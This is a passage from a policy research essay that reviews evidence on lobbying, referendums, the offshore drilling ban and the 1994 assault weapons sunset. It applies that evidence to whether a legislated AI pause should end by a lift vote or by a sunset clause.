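Comparisons of spending and success can mislead because groups choose which fights to spend on. Some researchers get around this by looking for something that changes how much a group lobbies but should not otherwise affect the result. Goldstein and You (2017) used direct flights to Washington, which make lobbying easier for a city. They found that 10 percent more lobbying spending brought a city about 10 percent more in earmarks, which are funds Congress sets aside for named projects. The average city spent about $20,000 on lobbying and received about $1 million in earmarks, so an extra $2,000 would bring in about $100,000. Lerner points out that a direct flight might also make legislators more familiar with the city, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of lobbying.

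De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimated that universities got about $5 in earmarks for each extra dollar of lobbying, but only if they had a representative on one of the committees that write spending bills. The Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014) concludes that the best evidence that spending works comes from narrow benefits such as earmarks and tax loopholes. Hardly anyone organizes against a single earmark. An obscure exemption from an AI pause for one company or one type of model might also pass with little opposition, but a bill to end the pause would not.

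Money seems to have a much smaller effect on broader policies. The economist Karam Kang followed individual energy policies from bill to bill, because a policy can fail in one and pass in another. For example, a tax provision for solar energy failed with its original bill, then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. The London School of Economics' *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* reports the study's estimate that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because supporters' and opponents' spending canceled out. A group with no rivals would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points.

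At Kang's rate, $3 million of lobbying still pays for itself if the group values the policy at more than $250 million, because 1.2 percent of $250 million is $3 million. An early end to a pause could easily be worth more than that to a frontier AI company. The companies would therefore have reason to spend heavily even if each million barely improved their chances, so heavy spending would not by itself mean they were about to win.

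### Choosing which bills to sponsor

Some newer studies examine what interest groups do before a bill reaches a vote. Kroeger (2022) found that bills in California's legislature were more likely to become law if an interest group had sponsored them. Influence could explain this pattern, but Bos (2025), in *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage*, shows that it could also arise if groups avoid fights they expect to lose.

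In Bos's model, policy is a point between −1 and 1, and two interest groups want opposite ends. Each group's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the group's ideal. A legislator, or the group that agrees with the legislator, proposes a change. Both groups then put effort into the contest, and the one that puts in more wins. Neither gets its effort back.

Suppose the policy starts at 0 and effort costs both groups the same. Moving it to 0.5 cuts the supporters' loss from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. It raises the opponents' loss from 1 to 2.25, so they have 1.25 at stake and lobby harder. In a contest of this kind, the group with less at stake wins with a probability equal to half the ratio of its stake to the other group's. Here that is half of 0.75 ÷ 1.25, or 30 percent.

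| Size of the change | Gain to supporters | Loss to opponents | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 17% |

On average, the group with less at stake spends as much effort as it stands to gain, so it has no reason to sponsor a bill unless the opposition is weak. The bills it does sponsor therefore tend to pass. A legislator who doesn't have to put in that effort may introduce the other bills anyway, and most of them fail. Bos's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much of Kroeger's result comes from this selection.

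In Bos's model, whoever defends the legal default has an advantage, especially against a large change. If lifting a pause requires a vote, the model gives a small exemption better odds than outright repeal, as Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model does. But Bos's model allows no amendments once a bill is introduced. Bos defends that choice by citing Christine Mahoney's *Brussels versus the Beltway* (2008), which suggests that American proposals usually either fail or pass without much amendment. That is closer to the pattern on the 98 issues.

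These studies give little reason to revise the earlier finding on money. Lerner is 80 percent confident that well-funded groups are generally no more likely to succeed than their poorer opponents, and 60 percent confident that the side that lobbies more is slightly more likely to win. Almost all the published papers he found report an effect, which suggests that some papers finding no effect went unpublished and that the published effects are too large.

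### European business on the defensive

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts most new EU legislation. The Council, which represents national governments, must approve it, and the elected European Parliament usually must too. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They drew the proposals at random but, with six exceptions, kept only those that at least two of five major newspapers had mentioned. They interviewed Commission officials and identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by organizations outside the EU institutions, 651 of them by businesses.

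For each issue, the officials placed everyone's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the legal default, which the researchers call the reversion point. An organization's success is the distance from its preferred policy to the reversion point, minus the distance from that policy to the outcome.

One proposal set limits on tire noise. Tire and car makers wanted no new limits, at 0 on the scale, which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limits, at 100. The outcome was 75, so the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75 and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = +75.

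Dür and colleagues deliberately measured success against the reversion point, the policy that would apply if a proposal failed, and note that it differs from existing policy when a law has a sunset clause. Under their measure, supporters who renewed an expiring AI pause would score a large gain, whereas the 98-issue study would have counted them as keeping existing policy. The reversion point and existing policy were the same in nearly all of the European cases, so the results can't show how expiring laws fare.

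Citizen groups did much better than businesses. They gained on 65 percent of their positions and lost on 12 percent, while businesses gained on 39 percent and lost on 44 percent. The average score was about 25 for citizen groups and −2 for businesses. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for how close each organization was to the Commission's position and how much technical knowledge it had. They had no data on lobbying budgets, but staff size made no significant difference among the organizations for which they knew it.

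Under this scoring, a company that wants no change can never score above zero, even if it gets exactly what it wants, and 36 percent of the business positions were for no change. The main result held when the researchers removed organizations that could not gain. How often policy stayed roughly the same is a better basis for comparison with Washington. In Europe, the outcome was within ten points of the reversion point on 27 percent of issues. In the American study, policy had not changed after four years on 59 percent of issues.

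Most European Commission proposals become law. Of the 125 it introduced in 2008, 108 had been adopted by the time of the study, nine were pending and eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Dür and colleagues argue that the Commission gains authority by producing legislation and loses standing when a proposal fails, so it checks for support before making one. Much of what it can propose is regulation, which citizen groups often want and businesses often oppose. Companies in Brussels therefore tend to defend existing policy against proposals that have a good chance of passing.

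### When European business did better

Business did better when organizations disagreed less with one another and when the European Parliament had a limited role, as it does under the EU's consultation procedure, where it only gives an opinion. Under the ordinary procedure, Parliament has an equal say with the Council.

| Situation | Average business score | Average citizen group score |
|---|---|---|
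| Low conflict | 10 | 16 |
| High conflict | −9 | 28 |
| Ordinary procedure | −3 | 31 |
| Consultation procedure | 24 | 14 |

Dür and colleagues measured conflict by how widely organizations' positions were spread. In their model, business is 17 points ahead of citizen groups when there is no conflict, though this lead is only weakly significant. The lead shrinks by 0.97 points for each point of conflict and disappears at about 17.5. At the sample's average conflict of 37, business is about 19 points behind. On the 39 issues that no citizen group lobbied on, businesses gained almost 8 points on average. An AI pause would be a high-conflict issue, so AI companies would want to move the argument to technical details that fewer people follow.

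Two earlier books on lobbying in the EU, Mahoney's and Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), concluded that whether a group represents business or citizens makes no difference to its success. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. Suppose one organization wants a policy at 20 on a scale, another wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Both are 15 points away and look equally successful. But if policy would otherwise have stayed at 20, the first has lost 15 points and the second has gained 15. Researchers who don't record the legal default can miss this difference.

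None of the three supports the idea that business usually wins in Brussels. However, Dür and colleagues started with proposals that the Commission had already made, so their data would miss any case where companies had persuaded it to leave a subject alone. Klüver found that business can influence the Commission's plans at an early stage. Dür and colleagues reply that business strongly opposed many of the proposals in their sample, so it can't have controlled the agenda completely. That is reasonable, but we still don't know how many proposals companies prevented.

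### Who controls the agenda

The difference between Brussels and Washington is partly due to sampling. Many of the 98 American issues never reached a floor vote. If European researchers had included every change that somebody in Brussels wanted, they would have found existing policy surviving more often.

American proposals also do much better when someone powerful puts them forward. In McKay and Webb's model, a proposal with the president's support had an 81 percent chance of adoption, close to the 86 percent of the Commission's 2008 proposals that became law. The two figures come from different decades and different kinds of proposal, so the similarity may be partly luck. But they suggest that existing policy is well protected only while the people who control the agenda don't want to change it.

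A lift vote would therefore protect an AI pause best when committee chairs, party leaders and the president did not want to reopen it. If they wanted to end it, its supporters would be in much the same position as European companies facing a Commission proposal. A sunset would be less dangerous than the average figures imply if the president and congressional leaders wanted the pause renewed. But supporters choosing a sunset today would have to guess who will hold those positions when the law expires.

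## What close referendums show about laws that stay in force

Lobbying studies usually follow an issue for about four years, and most begin with issues that people are already fighting over. But a law can last for decades, and for much of that time nobody may be trying to change it. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, summarizes his research on more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. He found that the result of a single close vote still affected which laws were in force a century later.

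### Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses

Freitas-Groff wanted to know whether a law would be in force today if the vote on it had gone the other way. Counting how many old laws survive can't show how much the original vote mattered, because popular laws tend to last, and their backers would probably have passed them later if they had lost the first vote.

Freitas-Groff's method, regression discontinuity, compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. A measure that won 70 percent of the vote probably differs in many ways from one that won 30 percent, but measures that won 50.5 and 49.5 percent are much more alike, and turnout that day might have decided both. If the measures that barely passed are in force far more often decades later, passing is the likely reason. He used referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually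 50 percent.

The method fails if the two groups differ in some other way, or if somebody can push results over the threshold. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked for both problems when they applied it to 1,640 local votes on preserving open land. Towns that narrowly passed a measure had similar incomes and education levels to towns that narrowly rejected one, and results did not cluster suspiciously just above the threshold. A conventional comparison of towns that passed and rejected measures gave results that differed from those of the close-vote method by a factor of about ten.

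### A century after the vote

Among the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force 100 years later. Just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because campaigners had passed them at a later attempt. He estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force by more than 40 percentage points at 20, 40 and 100 years.

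The gap starts at about 100 points because at first only the winners become law. It takes about 50 years to fall by half. Of the roughly 60 points lost over the century, nearly 40 come from losers that eventually passed and a little over 20 from winners that stopped being law. Many of the losers passed within the first few years or decades, and after that the figures level off.

The effect lasted about as long for important policies as for minor ones, whether Freitas-Groff rated importance on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of a policy's impact on state finances. This suggests that triviality doesn't explain why these laws survive. The policy's subject and political leaning made no difference either. When he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect grew, because states often repeal such laws.

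He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums in other countries. Repeal also seems uncommon among laws that state legislatures pass. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) studied how 602 policies spread between states, and its main source doesn't record repeals "since such events are rare". But that source leans toward uncontroversial laws, and an AI pause would have much more determined opponents. Of the source's about 700 policies, 187 come from a commission that concentrates on nonpartisan legislation and 104 mostly concern certification for professions.

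These survival rates look very different from the results of the 98-issue study, in which 40 policies changed within four years. Lobbyists were fighting over all of those issues, whereas Freitas-Groff started from a vote and followed the policy whether or not anybody still cared about it. His figures describe what usually happens to a law, including during long stretches when nobody challenges it, so they are probably too high for a law under constant attack.

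### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop thinking about them. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then drifts back toward normal, so few people have a reason to propose repealing a measure that narrowly passed or to retry one that narrowly failed. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he concludes that many policies are in place, or not, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

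He found no evidence for two other explanations, that voters come to like a policy after living with it or that a policy creates its own supporters. The political scientist Eric Patashnik gives the second explanation much more weight. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he argued that laws last when they build a coalition with a stake in them and when people make investments that would be hard to reverse. Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, is the standard example. Patashnik and Zelizer write in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that it gave its recipients a deep sense of entitlement and kept steady support in Congress.

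Both accounts could be right about different laws. Medicare pays for care that millions of people can see, while many referendums concern policies that few voters notice. A pause would have trouble building support the way Medicare did, because its main benefit would be a disaster that didn't happen. Patashnik similarly argues that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even when they do a lot of good. Supporters of a pause would therefore depend more on its opponents losing interest.

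### Policies that people keep noticing

The effect of a vote was weaker for policies that directly affected more people and for those that received more news coverage before the election season. Freitas-Groff thinks this supports his explanation, since interest in these policies should fade less. He describes the difference as real but not dramatic.

Votes also seem to matter less when a policy can be adjusted by degrees. He found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes. If weaker versions count, the original vote may make little lasting difference. A campaign that failed to raise a tax by 2 percent can ask for 1 percent later, but a campaign to ban something outright has no obvious compromise.

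An AI pause would have both weaknesses. It would hold back some of the world's most valuable companies, so newspapers would cover it closely. Congress could also adjust it in many ways, such as by changing the size of training run it covers or exempting medical research. So the 40-point estimate is probably too high for a pause.

Another complication is that a pause would need more than a narrow majority in the Senate. The closest match in the study is a group of states where referendums need a supermajority. Results there were broadly similar, with slightly fewer repeals. There was also some sign that failed measures were more likely to pass in the following decade, but the estimates are noisy. A simulation Freitas-Groff added to a later version of the paper suggests the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support, because such measures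 are more likely to pass eventually even if they lose the first time.

Party politics has also changed since the oldest laws in the sample passed. DellaVigna and Kim found that before 2000 a state was most likely to adopt a policy if its neighbors had. Since then, the strongest predictor has been whether states under the same party's control had adopted it. When one party gains full control of a state government, laws it favors are now more likely to pass, which was not true in earlier decades. Repeals have probably become more partisan too, though their data can't show this. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whom Patashnik cites, found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed by one party alone than one with support from half of each party. Supporters of a pause would have good reason to seek votes from both parties, even if one party could pass it alone.

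### The first ten years

Few people who want an AI pause need it to last a century. The early years matter most, and laws are most vulnerable then. Patashnik cites a study of federal programs by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in which a program had a 4 or 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programs change or end within a decade, and about a tenth end completely. Programs that survive the decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

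After a close vote on open land, the defeated side can return quickly. Within five years, towns that had narrowly rejected a measure held an average of 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly passed one, and they passed 0.28 more. Much of the difference appeared in the first year. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the towns that had first rejected a measure tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. On average, though, conservation funding in these towns never caught up with that in towns that had passed a measure the first time.

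Both findings fit Freitas-Groff's pattern, in which most of the catching up happens early. They also make his results less reassuring for a pause's supporters. Attention may eventually fade, but a five-year pause could end before it does. AI companies that narrowly lost a vote to lift the pause could try again within months, while the people and money behind their first campaign were still in place.

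### What fading attention means for the ending rule

Freitas-Groff compared policies that passed with policies that failed. He did not test different ending rules, but his results bear on the choice between them because the side that narrowly loses may win later but usually doesn't. That side would be the companies if a bill to lift a pause narrowly failed, and the pause's supporters if a bill to renew it narrowly failed. The supporters would then have to win back a pause that had already ended.

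If attention fades on all sides, few people will push to change the default, so a pause with a lift vote is likely to survive and a pause with a sunset is likely to lapse. The expiry date does bring the issue back before lawmakers, as Hamilton hoped it would for army funding, but supporters may struggle to rebuild the concern that got the law passed.

The companies are unlikely to forget about a law that stops them from building their next product. Patashnik warns that organized groups that lose the fight over a law often regroup and return later. He expects trouble for policies that, like a pause, impose large losses on a few groups and spread their benefits thinly. Congress never repealed the whole Affordable Care Act, but it repealed the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to control costs. A pause could similarly stay in force but lose the provisions that companies found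 most costly.

The effect on each ending rule depends on who else is still paying attention.

| Who still pays attention | Pause with a lift vote | Pause with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Probably continues | Probably lapses |
| Mainly AI companies | Continues unless companies win over enough of Congress | Probably lapses |
| Companies and the public | Faces repeated attempts to end it | Has its best chance of renewal |

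The middle row seems most likely a few years after a pause passes, if no new accident revives public concern. If lifting the pause required a vote, constant attention from the companies would weaken that protection without removing it. If the pause had a sunset, the companies could more easily stop its renewal when few voters were watching. High attention on both sides would narrow the gap between the two rules, because supporters could more easily renew a pause and companies could more easily get a vote on lifting one.

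Patashnik's advice on expiry dates supports the same conclusion. When Democrats were deciding which programs in President Biden's social spending bill to make temporary, Patashnik recommended short terms for those that would quickly build a strong constituency, such as dental benefits for older people. Where the beneficiaries were scattered or politically weak, he recommended making the program as permanent as possible, or at least having it last a decade. By that reasoning, a pause is a poor candidate for a short term. But the advice is only useful if lawmakers can get the votes for a longer term, and supporters of a pause might not be able to get them.

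Even under a lift vote, supporters would need to keep some interest in the pause. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Freitas-Groff's summary, distinguished how long a law stays in force from how long it has an effect, and asked for evidence on outcomes such as the number of hens in cages. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that new technology may make them irrelevant before politicians repeal them. A pause that covers only training runs above a fixed amount of computing power could become irrelevant quickly. If better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing power, the pause would remain law but stop less and less of the work it was meant to stop. Supporters would then have to pass a new bill to lower the limit, unless the law let a regulator do it.

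## The American ban on offshore drilling, renewed every year until 2008

From fiscal year 1982 to fiscal year 2008, Congress banned oil leasing in much of the seabed off the American coast, one year at a time. The ban shows that an expiry date does not always favor a law's opponents. It lasted 27 years because Congress kept it inside a bill that had to pass anyway, and it ended when its supporters were no longer willing to hold up that bill.

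### How a funding rider works

Companies need a lease from the Interior Department to drill in federal waters, which usually start three nautical miles from shore. A 1953 law, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, lets the department sell these leases. Congress left that power in place but added a rider, a clause that attaches a policy to a spending bill, to the department's yearly funding law. The rider barred spending on leasing in certain waters, so the department could not prepare or hold sales there.

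A rider of this kind normally lasts only as long as the money it restricts. Federal funding laws cover a fiscal year, which ends on September 30. Unless Congress put the ban in the next funding law, it would end that day and leasing could legally resume.

The first rider covered only California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. Coastal states and environmental groups then argued that leasing elsewhere could do irreversible damage, and Congress extended the ban to other coasts. But the area it covered varied a lot in the early years, according to figures in Hagerty's *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (2011).

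| Year | Acres closed | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 35 million | Central and northern California, mid-Atlantic |
| 1984 | 54 million | California, North Atlantic, eastern Gulf of Mexico |
| 1985 | 45 million | California, North Atlantic |
| 1986–1988 | 8 million | North Atlantic |
| 1989 | 33 million | Northern California, North Atlantic, eastern Gulf |
| 1990 | 84 million | California, North and mid-Atlantic, eastern Gulf, North Aleutian Basin in Alaska |

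In 1986 Congress removed more than four fifths of the area the ban covered, including the waters off California, where the ban had begun. Supporters later got California's waters covered again. Counting the yearly renewals makes the ban look more secure than it was, because Congress could renew it and still drop most of the area it covered.

The ban's one-year term also caused problems for companies. The Interior Department plans lease sales five years at a time, and an offshore project can take years to go from discovery to production. Hagerty writes that the yearly changes disrupted many projects because nobody could predict where the ban would apply next. A one-year ban can probably discourage investment for much longer than a year if companies expect Congress to renew it.

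### Why renewal was the easy part

Congress has to fund the Interior Department every year, and a House subcommittee writes an early draft of the bill. Once that draft included the drilling ban, supporters could keep it by voting down changes. Opponents had to pass an amendment to remove it or persuade the people negotiating the final bill to drop it. In practice, the oil industry was the challenger, even though the ban would expire unless Congress renewed it.

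The same method would help the 52 senators in the earlier example, who couldn't renew an AI pause through a separate bill. If a committee has already put the renewal in a funding bill, the 52 can vote down an amendment to remove it. The 48 opponents could still filibuster the whole bill, but that would delay government funding.

Opponents of the drilling ban tried several ways around it:

- In May 2005 Representative Ernest Istook offered an amendment to open the eastern Gulf, which failed on a point of order, an objection that it broke House rules. The House then voted down Representative John Peterson's amendment to allow drilling for natural gas.
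- In October 2005 the House Resources Committee approved a plan to let states opt out of the ban in return for more of the royalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* (2005). The committee put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which senators can't filibuster, but the ban stayed in place.
- In June 2006 the House voted 232 to 187 to let states ask for leasing off their coasts. The Senate passed a much narrower bill, 71 to 25, which became law that December as part of a tax bill. It opened about 8.3 million acres in the Gulf and closed nearly all of the eastern Gulf until 2022.
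- In 2008 a House subcommittee voted 9 to 6 against removing the rider from the next funding bill.

The 2006 vote suggests how much the rider helped the ban survive. A clear House majority wanted to loosen the ban, but Congress still renewed it for the next two years. Some of that majority may have wanted only to give states a choice, so the vote doesn't prove that the House would have let the whole ban expire. Still, House leaders who wanted more drilling could have blocked a separate renewal bill by not bringing it to a vote.

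People who write the draft can also end part of a ban quietly by leaving it out. When Alaska's members of Congress asked for the North Aleutian Basin to be open to leasing, Congress omitted it from the rider for fiscal year 2004, which lifted the ban there without a separate bill.

Yearly renewal is risky even when each vote is fairly safe. The drilling ban got through 26 renewals and failed on the 27th. A ban with a 90 percent chance of renewal each year would have about a 6 percent chance of getting through 26 in a row, so the drilling ban's chance was probably above 90 percent in most years. One failure in 27 attempts is a rate of just under 4 percent, at which about three in ten bans would end within ten years. A typical yearly ban might do worse, because this one is well known partly for lasting so long.

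Congress couldn't pause AI with the same rider unless it also passed another law. Oil companies need a federal lease, so Congress could stop them by denying the Interior Department money to issue one. AI companies don't generally need a federal permit to train a model, so cutting off an agency's money would not stop them. Congress could first require a permit and then use a rider to bar the agency from issuing any. Or it could pass a pause with an expiry date and use each year's funding bill to move the date back.

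The drilling ban also had supporters that an AI pause might lack. Coastal states worried about their beaches and tourism, so their representatives had local reasons to defend the rider every year.

### The president's separate ban

In 1990, under pressure from California, Florida and others, President George H. W. Bush barred the Interior Department until 2000 from leasing the areas covered by the rider. He used section 12(a) of the 1953 law, which lets a president withdraw unleased waters from sale. In 1998, President Clinton extended the order until 2012.

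From 1990, drilling could resume in most of these waters only if both Congress and the president ended their bans. If Congress had failed to renew its ban in 1995, for example, Bush's order would have kept the waters closed. This may have made the yearly renewals easier to win, because the industry had less reason to fight the rider while the presidential ban stood. The presidential ban didn't need a yearly vote, but a president who wanted to drill could lift it without Congress.

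### How the ban ended in 2008

By August 2008, crude oil prices had nearly doubled in a year and reached record levels, according to *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* (Humphries, 2008). On June 18, President George W. Bush called for an end to the congressional and presidential bans but said he would wait for Congress to act first. On July 14, he lifted the presidential ban without waiting. Bush had signed funding laws containing the rider every year since 2001, so his support for drilling had not previously been enough to end the congressional ban.

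Lifting the presidential ban left the rider as the only barrier in most of the closed waters, and the rider was due to expire eleven weeks later. The Democratic-controlled House then passed a compromise that would have opened waters more than 100 miles from shore, and those between 50 and 100 miles out if the neighboring state agreed.

Congress also needed a stopgap bill to fund the government after September 30. Bush threatened to veto one that kept the ban, and on September 23 Democratic leaders took the ban out, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Democrats remove OCS leasing bans from continuing resolution* (2008) reported. A spokesman for Speaker Nancy Pelosi said that David Obey, the House's chief negotiator on spending, had "negotiated the best package he could get." Congress was also dealing with a banking crisis, and the spokesman said the deal avoided a budget standoff. The White House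 had called any new drilling provision "a nonstarter," and Democrats planned to return to the subject under the next president.

Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain why Bush could refuse a compromise. Without a deal, there would be no congressional ban at all, which suited him better than a ban limited to waters near the coast. Democrats could have improved their position only by convincing him that they would let the government shut down. That threat would have been hard to believe with an election five weeks after the deadline and gasoline around $4 a gallon.

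The rider expired on September 30. In March 2009, under President Obama, Congress passed a funding law for the rest of the fiscal year and again left it out. Members who wanted the ban back could no longer renew it by leaving last year's language in the draft, so they had to reopen an argument that their own leaders had conceded, even though their party now held the presidency and both chambers.

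### Lobbying, prices and the election

Oil companies had wanted access to these waters for years, so their wish to drill can't explain why the ban ended in 2008. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican who supported drilling, said few people thought his bill to lift the ban had much chance when he introduced it on May 1. Less than five months later, Democratic leaders dropped the rider. Domenici credited public anger over gasoline prices, and other Republicans told the Oil & Gas Journal much the same. They had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. The approaching election gave Democrats more reason to fear that anger, and the banking crisis made a government shutdown more damaging.

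The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of oil prices because expensive oil also made leases more valuable. In March 2008 companies bid a record $3.7 billion at a sale in the central Gulf, where leasing was legal. They would have had more reason to lobby for new areas at the same time as voters had more reason to support drilling.

Earlier campaigns may have helped too. In 2005, over strong opposition, Congress ordered a survey of offshore oil and gas. The resulting estimate of 86 billion barrels of undiscovered oil gave supporters of drilling a large number to cite when prices rose. But more than half of that oil was in the Gulf, much of which was already open to drilling.

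Even so, there is little sign that lobbying won over a majority in Congress that year. The subcommittee had voted to keep the ban, and the House's compromise would have kept part of it. The ban ended mainly because the president was now willing to veto the funding bill and congressional leaders were unwilling to risk a shutdown. This fits the 98-issue study, in which the administration's position predicted outcomes much better than resources did. High prices probably mattered most in 2008, because they gave Bush a popular reason to threaten a veto, which the yearly deadline had always allowed him to do.

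The eastern Gulf provides some evidence that the ending rule also mattered. The 2006 law had closed it until 2022, so supporters of the ban there didn't need to win a vote in 2008. Bush's order in July did not affect it, because the ban there was now in a statute. Two Republican bills would have repealed the 2006 law, but neither passed. This longer ban stayed in place even though the yearly one ended under the same Congress, president and fuel prices.

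| Area in 2008 | Ban due to expire | What opponents needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic and Pacific coasts | September 30, 2008 | To block renewal | Congress's ban expired |
| Most of the eastern Gulf | 2022 | To pass a repeal | Ban continued |

The comparison isn't perfect, because the eastern Gulf might have stayed protected even if its ban had been up for renewal. Opposition to drilling was especially strong in Florida, and the military used part of the eastern Gulf. The 2006 law was also a recent bargain that had opened other waters and promised four Gulf states 37.5 percent of the revenue from some leases. But the effect of these differences would have had to be large, since the House compromise shows that even Democrats were prepared to loosen the ban elsewhere.

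### What happened after the rider expired

The lapse made leasing legal but did not require the Interior Department to lease anything. The department's existing five-year plan included only one formerly banned area, off Virginia, and the department later removed the sale tentatively set there for 2011. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf and caused a huge spill, which made offshore safety a central issue in the debate again. Hagerty reports that by May 2011 the department had held no lease sales in the areas that the rider had closed.

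California has gone much longer without a lease sale. Sales planned there would be the first since 1984, according to S&P Global, so the department sold no leases off California in the late 1980s, when the rider briefly stopped covering it, or in the 17 years after the whole rider expired. State opposition and the department's own choices probably account for some of what looks like the effect of Congress's ban.

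Supporters of an AI pause shouldn't expect this much time after a lapse. An oil company needs a government lease sale and then years of exploration, but an AI company with its computers ready could start a training run the day the pause ended. If supporters waited for a friendlier president to restore the pause, companies might already have built the models it was meant to prevent.

### Presidential withdrawals up to 2026

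After the rider expired, presidents more often used their own power to close waters. Obama and later Biden issued orders meant to be permanent. In 2017 President Trump tried to reopen waters that Obama had closed, and in 2019 a federal judge in Alaska ruled that he couldn't. The Congressional Research Service's *The Scope of Offshore Energy Withdrawals* (2026) explains that the 1953 law lets presidents close waters but doesn't clearly let them undo an earlier closure. Biden reversed Trump's order in 2021, and an appeals court then threw out the 2019 ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

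On January 6, 2025, two weeks before leaving office, Biden withdrew more than 625 million acres from offshore oil and gas leasing, with no expiry date. Trump rescinded the withdrawal on his first day back, as Michigan Public's *Trump is revoking Biden's offshore drilling ban. Last time, it didn't work* (2025) reported. That October, a federal judge in Louisiana ruled that Biden had exceeded his authority. The law allows withdrawals "from time to time," which the judge took to mean that later presidents must be able to change them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Alaska ruling.

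Environmental groups sued in Alaska over Trump's reversal. In August 2026 the judge dismissed their case because they had not shown that drilling would harm them soon (Farah 2026, *Trump’s offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*). She did not decide whether a president can cancel a permanent withdrawal, and the groups plan to try again if drilling gets closer.

For now, Trump's reversal stands. In November 2025 the Interior Department proposed up to 34 lease sales, including six off California between 2027 and 2030. It wanted the new program in place by October 2026, but in July the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the agency in charge, still listed two rounds of analysis and final approval as unfinished. The eastern Gulf remains closed under an order Trump signed in his first term, according to Fortune (2025). The department proposed sales in a newly drawn region next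 to it, at least 100 miles from Florida. WorkBoat reported that Florida Republicans still objected.

A president who acted alone to impose an AI pause would face a similar problem, although the legal details would depend on the statute behind the order. A successor could try to cancel the pause immediately, and companies might be training models long before a court decided whether the cancellation was legal.

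Congress has made leasing the default in part of the Gulf. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law requires 30 lease sales there, and the government held the third in August 2026. Companies bid on only about 0.4 percent of the acreage offered, although war with Iran had recently pushed oil prices to a four-year high, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). The sales will continue even if few companies bid, unless opponents get the law changed.

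## Two bans with expiry dates: assault weapons and Swiss genetically modified crops

The drilling ban came up for renewal every year as part of a bill that Congress had to pass. Most laws with an expiry date run for several years and are not part of such a bill. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although national polls that year showed most people wanted to keep it. In 2005 Swiss voters banned growing genetically modified crops for five years, and parliament has renewed that ban five times.

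### The price of the 1994 ban

Supporters of an assault weapons ban took five years to get one through Congress after a gunman killed five children at a California school in 1989. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2012), the concession that hurt them most was the sunset clause, which lawmakers added late. In KRCU's *Banning Assault Weapons Now Much More Difficult, '94 Aides Say*, former aides recall that the sunset clause and a short list of 19 banned guns were both needed to win enough support. The sponsors also agreed to let people keep guns they already owned (Michigan Public, 2019).

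The sponsors had few votes to spare. In 1993 the Senate added the ban to a crime bill by 56 votes to 43, after a motion to set it aside failed 51 to 49. The House passed its version in May 1994 by 216 to 214, according to *30 years ago federal assault weapon ban becomes law* (2024). The final crime bill passed the House by a wider margin that August, 235 to 195, with the help of 46 Republicans. A tied bill fails in the House, so one supporter switching sides in May would have defeated the ban. If even one of those 216 supporters would have voted against a ban with no end date, the ban probably passed only because it was set to expire after ten years.

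Other legislators seem to get similar help from sunsets. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Legislators may add a sunset when a bill is already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without one would mislead. Fagan and Bilgel instead used the number of children each legislator had as an outside influence on the choice of a sunset, much as Goldstein and You used direct flights to Washington. They estimate that a sunset raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 60 percentage points on average, and by about 20 points for the bills that had one.

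The 60-point figure is hard to believe when only a few percent of bills become law. Legislators with more children may also propose different kinds of bills, which would make the method invalid. The 20-point figure is more plausible and more relevant to a pause, because it describes bills whose sponsors thought a sunset was worth adding. If a sunset raised a pause's chance of passing from 10 to 30 percent, supporters would give up a lot by refusing it. A five-year pause that Congress never renewed would provide as much expected time in force as an open-ended one that lasted 15 years.

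### From failed repeal to expiry

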